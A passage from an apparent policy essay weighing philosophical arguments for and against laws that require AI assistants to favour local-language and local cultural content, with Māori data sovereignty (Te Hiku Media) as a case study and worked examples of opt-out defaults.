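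This argument depends on people actually finding the wider choice that trade brings. Cowen distinguishes how much diversity exists from how effectively people can enjoy it, which he calls operative diversity. Suppose an assistant names the same five popular films to everyone in Quebec and Norway. People who rely on it now see five films instead of the ten they had before trade, and the two places are as alike as under free trade, so variety has fallen both within each place and between them. Anyone who accepts Cowen's argument should therefore object to assistants that keep suggesting the same hits, though the remedy might be more varied suggestions rather than local ones.

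Cowen also concedes that trade will destroy some "precious and irreplaceable small cultures". Tahitians have neglected or abandoned traditional crafts such as fine bark cloth, although Polynesians are now much better off materially. Works in small languages are in a worse position than sculpture, because a collector in New York can enjoy an Inuit carving but can't read a novel in Inuktitut. Good machine translation could change that, and a novel that found readers abroad might need less protection at home.

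How much variety a country has gained or lost is also hard to measure. The review *Rootless Cosmopolites of the World, Unite!* (2003) finds Cowen's book only partly convincing because the book never defines diversity. A regulator enforcing a variety requirement would face the same problem, since 20 films can seem very different to a critic and much the same to someone who dislikes all of them.

### Users who asked for the best answer

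The simplest objection to a requirement is that the assistant would no longer work only for the user. Someone who asks for good films wants to watch a good film. If the law makes the assistant add a film for another reason, such as supporting the local industry, its advice also serves that purpose. On this view, competent adults can decide what to watch, so the state shouldn't interfere with the advice they get.

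The political theorist Chandran Kukathas would go further. He thinks the state should keep the peace between groups and be indifferent to whether their cultures flourish, and he calls attempts to do more "cultural engineering". In the European debate, Szczepanski's *Discoverability* (2026) raises the same worry, warning that the EU risks regulating citizens' cultural choices and noting that its institutions lack reliable data on the problem.

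The objection to such a requirement is strongest for factual questions, where a rule that replaces an accurate source with a less accurate local one harms the user. It is weaker when someone asks for five films, because hundreds of lists would be about equally good and one that includes a Quebec film may suit the user as well as any other. But it applies again if the user describes exactly what they want and gets a Quebec drama instead.

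Paternalism means interfering with people for their own good. Critics apply the term to rules requiring minority-language or local content, but a rule to keep a language or a film industry alive mainly benefits other people. It is more like a small tax, except that it takes a few seconds of each user's attention instead of money. Taxes can be fair if the benefit is real and the people who pay know about them. The benefit here is uncertain, since researchers haven't shown that including a film in an assistant's answers helps to sustain a culture. Users also can't object to a rule if they don't know it put a film on their list, so an assistant should say when a rule has affected its suggestions.

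The danger of state control is greater for news than for films, because a government that decides which outlets count as local can influence what people learn about it. A Russian law on local sources could be worded much like a Welsh one and still steer assistants away from sites such as the *Guardian*, which they now cite in Russian answers, and toward outlets that work under censorship.

Constitutional protection of speech limits this risk in some countries, but protection is weakest in the countries where the risk is greatest. A law could reduce the risk by covering only cultural works, much as the EU's television quota excludes news, and by using criteria that leave officials little discretion. French radio regulators count the words of a song, which leads to some silly results but makes it hard to punish singers for their opinions. But a law limited to films and music would not help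 a Welsh newspaper, and the audits have found the clearest failures in news.

### When the local majority writes the rule

The state has often threatened small languages, though it has appeared so far as their protector. Van Parijs describes how governments imposed national languages through compulsory schooling and military service, at the expense of local ones. A local-content law gives a similar power to the majority in the territory it covers.

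Habermas argues that if Quebec became culturally autonomous, it would exchange an English-speaking majority culture for a French-speaking one and would still have minorities of its own. An Innu speaker might face the same difficulty in Quebec that a French speaker faces in Canada. Quebec's new law already poses this risk on a small scale, since it gives large platforms no reason to show Indigenous works.

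Kymlicka tries to limit such harm by distinguishing external protections from internal restrictions. A group may protect itself against the economic and political power of the larger society, but may not restrict the freedom of its own members. The distinction is less clear for an assistant. A rule that ChatGPT must suggest French-language films protects Quebec against a foreign company. If the rule also applies when an Innu teenager asks for films, it promotes French works to someone whose own language is much more endangered.

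A group's leaders can also exaggerate how much its members agree, to strengthen their case to outsiders. When a ministry consults cultural organisations about what counts as local, it is likely to hear from established publishers and producers. It may not hear from young people who rap in a mixture of French, English and Haitian Creole, although their songs are equally local.

A further question is whether immigrants' languages deserve the same protection. Kymlicka gives the strongest rights to Indigenous peoples and national minorities, because larger states absorbed them by force, and weaker rights to immigrants, because they chose to leave their native culture. Critics could object that a child born in Montreal to Haitian parents made no such choice.

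Van Parijs prefers territorial language rules partly because schools and offices have fixed locations, so the simplest approach is to give each place a language. An assistant can use a different language for each user at almost no extra cost. A law about assistants could therefore protect Haitian Creole and Innu speakers in Montreal alongside French speakers, without choosing one language for the city.

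Drafters could protect a territory's smaller languages from the majority language by requiring that no local-content rule make any of them less visible. Counting those languages toward the main quota, as France does for radio, protects them less, because a station can meet the quota without playing any songs in them. A separate minimum for them would offer more protection, if enough works exist to fill it.

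### Communities that would rather keep control

Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster and technology charity in the far north of New Zealand, has put control ahead of the greater exposure that supporters of a requirement usually assume a community wants. Five iwi (tribes) own it collectively, according to a media release from RNZ, New Zealand's public radio service. The Spinoff's *Reclaiming the future* reports that it has more than 30 years of digitised recordings, with around 1,000 hours of Māori speech. Its speech-recognition system is 92% accurate in Māori and 82% in speech that mixes two languages.

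Te Hiku built its models only from material people had agreed to share, and contributors keep ownership of their recordings. The models' licence, named after *kaitiakitanga*, or guardianship, forbids using them for discrimination, surveillance or tracking. According to ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, everything Te Hiku releases must benefit Māori people.

The training data for Whisper, the speech-recognition model OpenAI released in 2022, included 1,381 hours of Māori, according to *Indigenous groups in NZ, US fear colonisation as AI learns languages* (Chandran, 2023). That is only about 0.2% of the model's 680,000 hours of audio, but more than Te Hiku's whole archive of Māori speech. In *OpenAI's Whisper is another case study in Colonisation*, Mahelona, Leoni and colleagues (2023) responded on behalf of Te Hiku's language project, Papa Reo. They asked who had given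 the developers access to Indigenous data and the right to release something built from it (quoted in Willison, 2023, *8th February 2023*).

They argue that knowledge about a family or tribe belongs to many people, so no single speaker, and certainly no website that hosts a recording, can sign it away. They conclude that the community should decide whether and how others use the recordings, even if the use would help the language. *Te Reo Irirangi o Te Hiku o Te Ika*, an academic article about the organisation, adds the historical reason that outsiders have long exploited Indigenous knowledge without consent, payment or recognition.

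Keegan, a researcher, acted on the same principle in deciding not to release a Māori voice model publicly (*Maori text to speech model spurns big techs values*, 2026). Keegan is discussing with three iwi, Waikato, Maniapoto and Raukawa, how they could become the model's guardians in place of the university.

Habermas's point that a mother tongue can't be anyone's private property supports an objection to withholding recordings. A teacher in Auckland who wants ChatGPT to speak better Māori has as much claim to the language as a tribal broadcaster does, and withholding recordings may leave this teacher with a worse assistant. But guardianship of particular recordings isn't ownership of the language. Te Hiku can decide who uses an elder's interview without having any say over what the teacher writes or publishes. Still, the teacher's loss matters, and Te Hiku's iwi can't consent or refuse on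 behalf of all Māori speakers.

A legal requirement could weaken Māori control over their language data. If every assistant had to speak Māori well, companies would need more Māori data and have a reason to take it wherever they could find it. A duty to cite Māori sources would pose less of a risk, because an assistant can link to Te Hiku's site without training on its archive. For Hausa, the most urgent need is for assistants to handle the language better.

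A law could handle both cases by letting a community exclude its material from training and answers, and by not counting that material among the sources an assistant should have used. It could also pay communities to build their own tools. Indigenous Business Review's *Teaching the machines to speak* reports that Papa Reo has seven years of public funding to create a platform where smaller Indigenous communities can develop speech recognition and other AI tools while keeping control of their data. CODI likewise treats community governance as one of three things a language needs in AI, alongside technical readiness and cultural representation.

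### What each argument would let a law require

The four kinds of requirement are a standard for answering in a language, a duty to include local sources, a quota on finished answers, and disclosure or a user setting. In the table, "for" means the argument gives a reason to adopt the requirement, "against" means it gives a reason to reject it, and "neither" means it does not settle whether to adopt it.

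| Argument | Language standard | Local sources | Quota on answers | Disclosure or setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Culture supplies people's options | For | For, if users would otherwise miss them | Weakly for | For, but it misses people who don't know what to ask for |
| Individual choices erode a shared language | For | For sources in the language | Neither | Too weak, since people can still switch |
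| Defaults already steer users | Neither | Neither | Neither | For |
| People mix cultures | For | For, as part of a varied list | Against | For |
| Cultures must convince their members | For | For, if users can refuse | Against, if it guarantees an audience | For |
| Exchange widens choice | For | Neither | Against | For |
| Users asked for the best answer | For | Against, if the source is worse | Against | For |

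The arguments against a requirement have less force against a language standard, because an assistant that works in Welsh gives Welsh speakers another option without removing any. Companies would still bear the cost, and communities like Te Hiku would want a say over the data. Even the arguments for preservation give little support to a quota on local content in answers, since Kymlicka's argument is about having options and Van Parijs's is about language.

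A default that favours local content but that users can switch off is a compromise between a duty and an optional setting. This is compatible with Habermas's argument, because people remain free to refuse. It also meets most of the objection about the best answer, if the switch is easy to find and the assistant says that the default is on. Kukathas would still object, because the state would be choosing a starting point to help a culture.

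Letting users switch to English may only partly bring back the problem of individual choices, though supporters of preservation might expect it to return in full. In the example of the 1,000 bilingual speakers, suppose the assistant answers in the local language by default and 10% of them switch to English. The other 900 each get 4.5, slightly less than the 5 they would get if nobody switched and much more than the 2 they would get if everyone did.

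The default works in this example because most people leave it alone, which should concern defenders of autonomy. Some of the 900 may prefer the local language, but others may not have noticed the switch. Telling people about the switch more clearly would better respect their choices, but the default might then do less to preserve the language because more people might opt out.

Whether an assistant should suggest local content by default depends heavily on how many users would want it. Suppose 1,000 teenagers in Montreal use an assistant, 600 would like Quebec films among the suggestions and 400 would not, and only 10% of each group ever change a setting. Including the films by default would give 360 teenagers suggestions they don't want, while leaving them out would mean 540 miss suggestions they would have liked. If only 300 wanted the films, 630 would get unwanted suggestions with the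 default on and 270 would miss out with it off, which favours leaving it off.

But the two mistakes may not be equally bad. Skipping an unwanted title takes a second, while a missed film might have been a favourite. If an unwanted suggestion is only a third as bad as a missed film, the 630 unwanted suggestions are as bad as 210 missed films, and the default should be on even though most of the teenagers don't want the films. Before the law sets any default, a regulator could have assistants ask a few thousand randomly chosen users whether they want the films.
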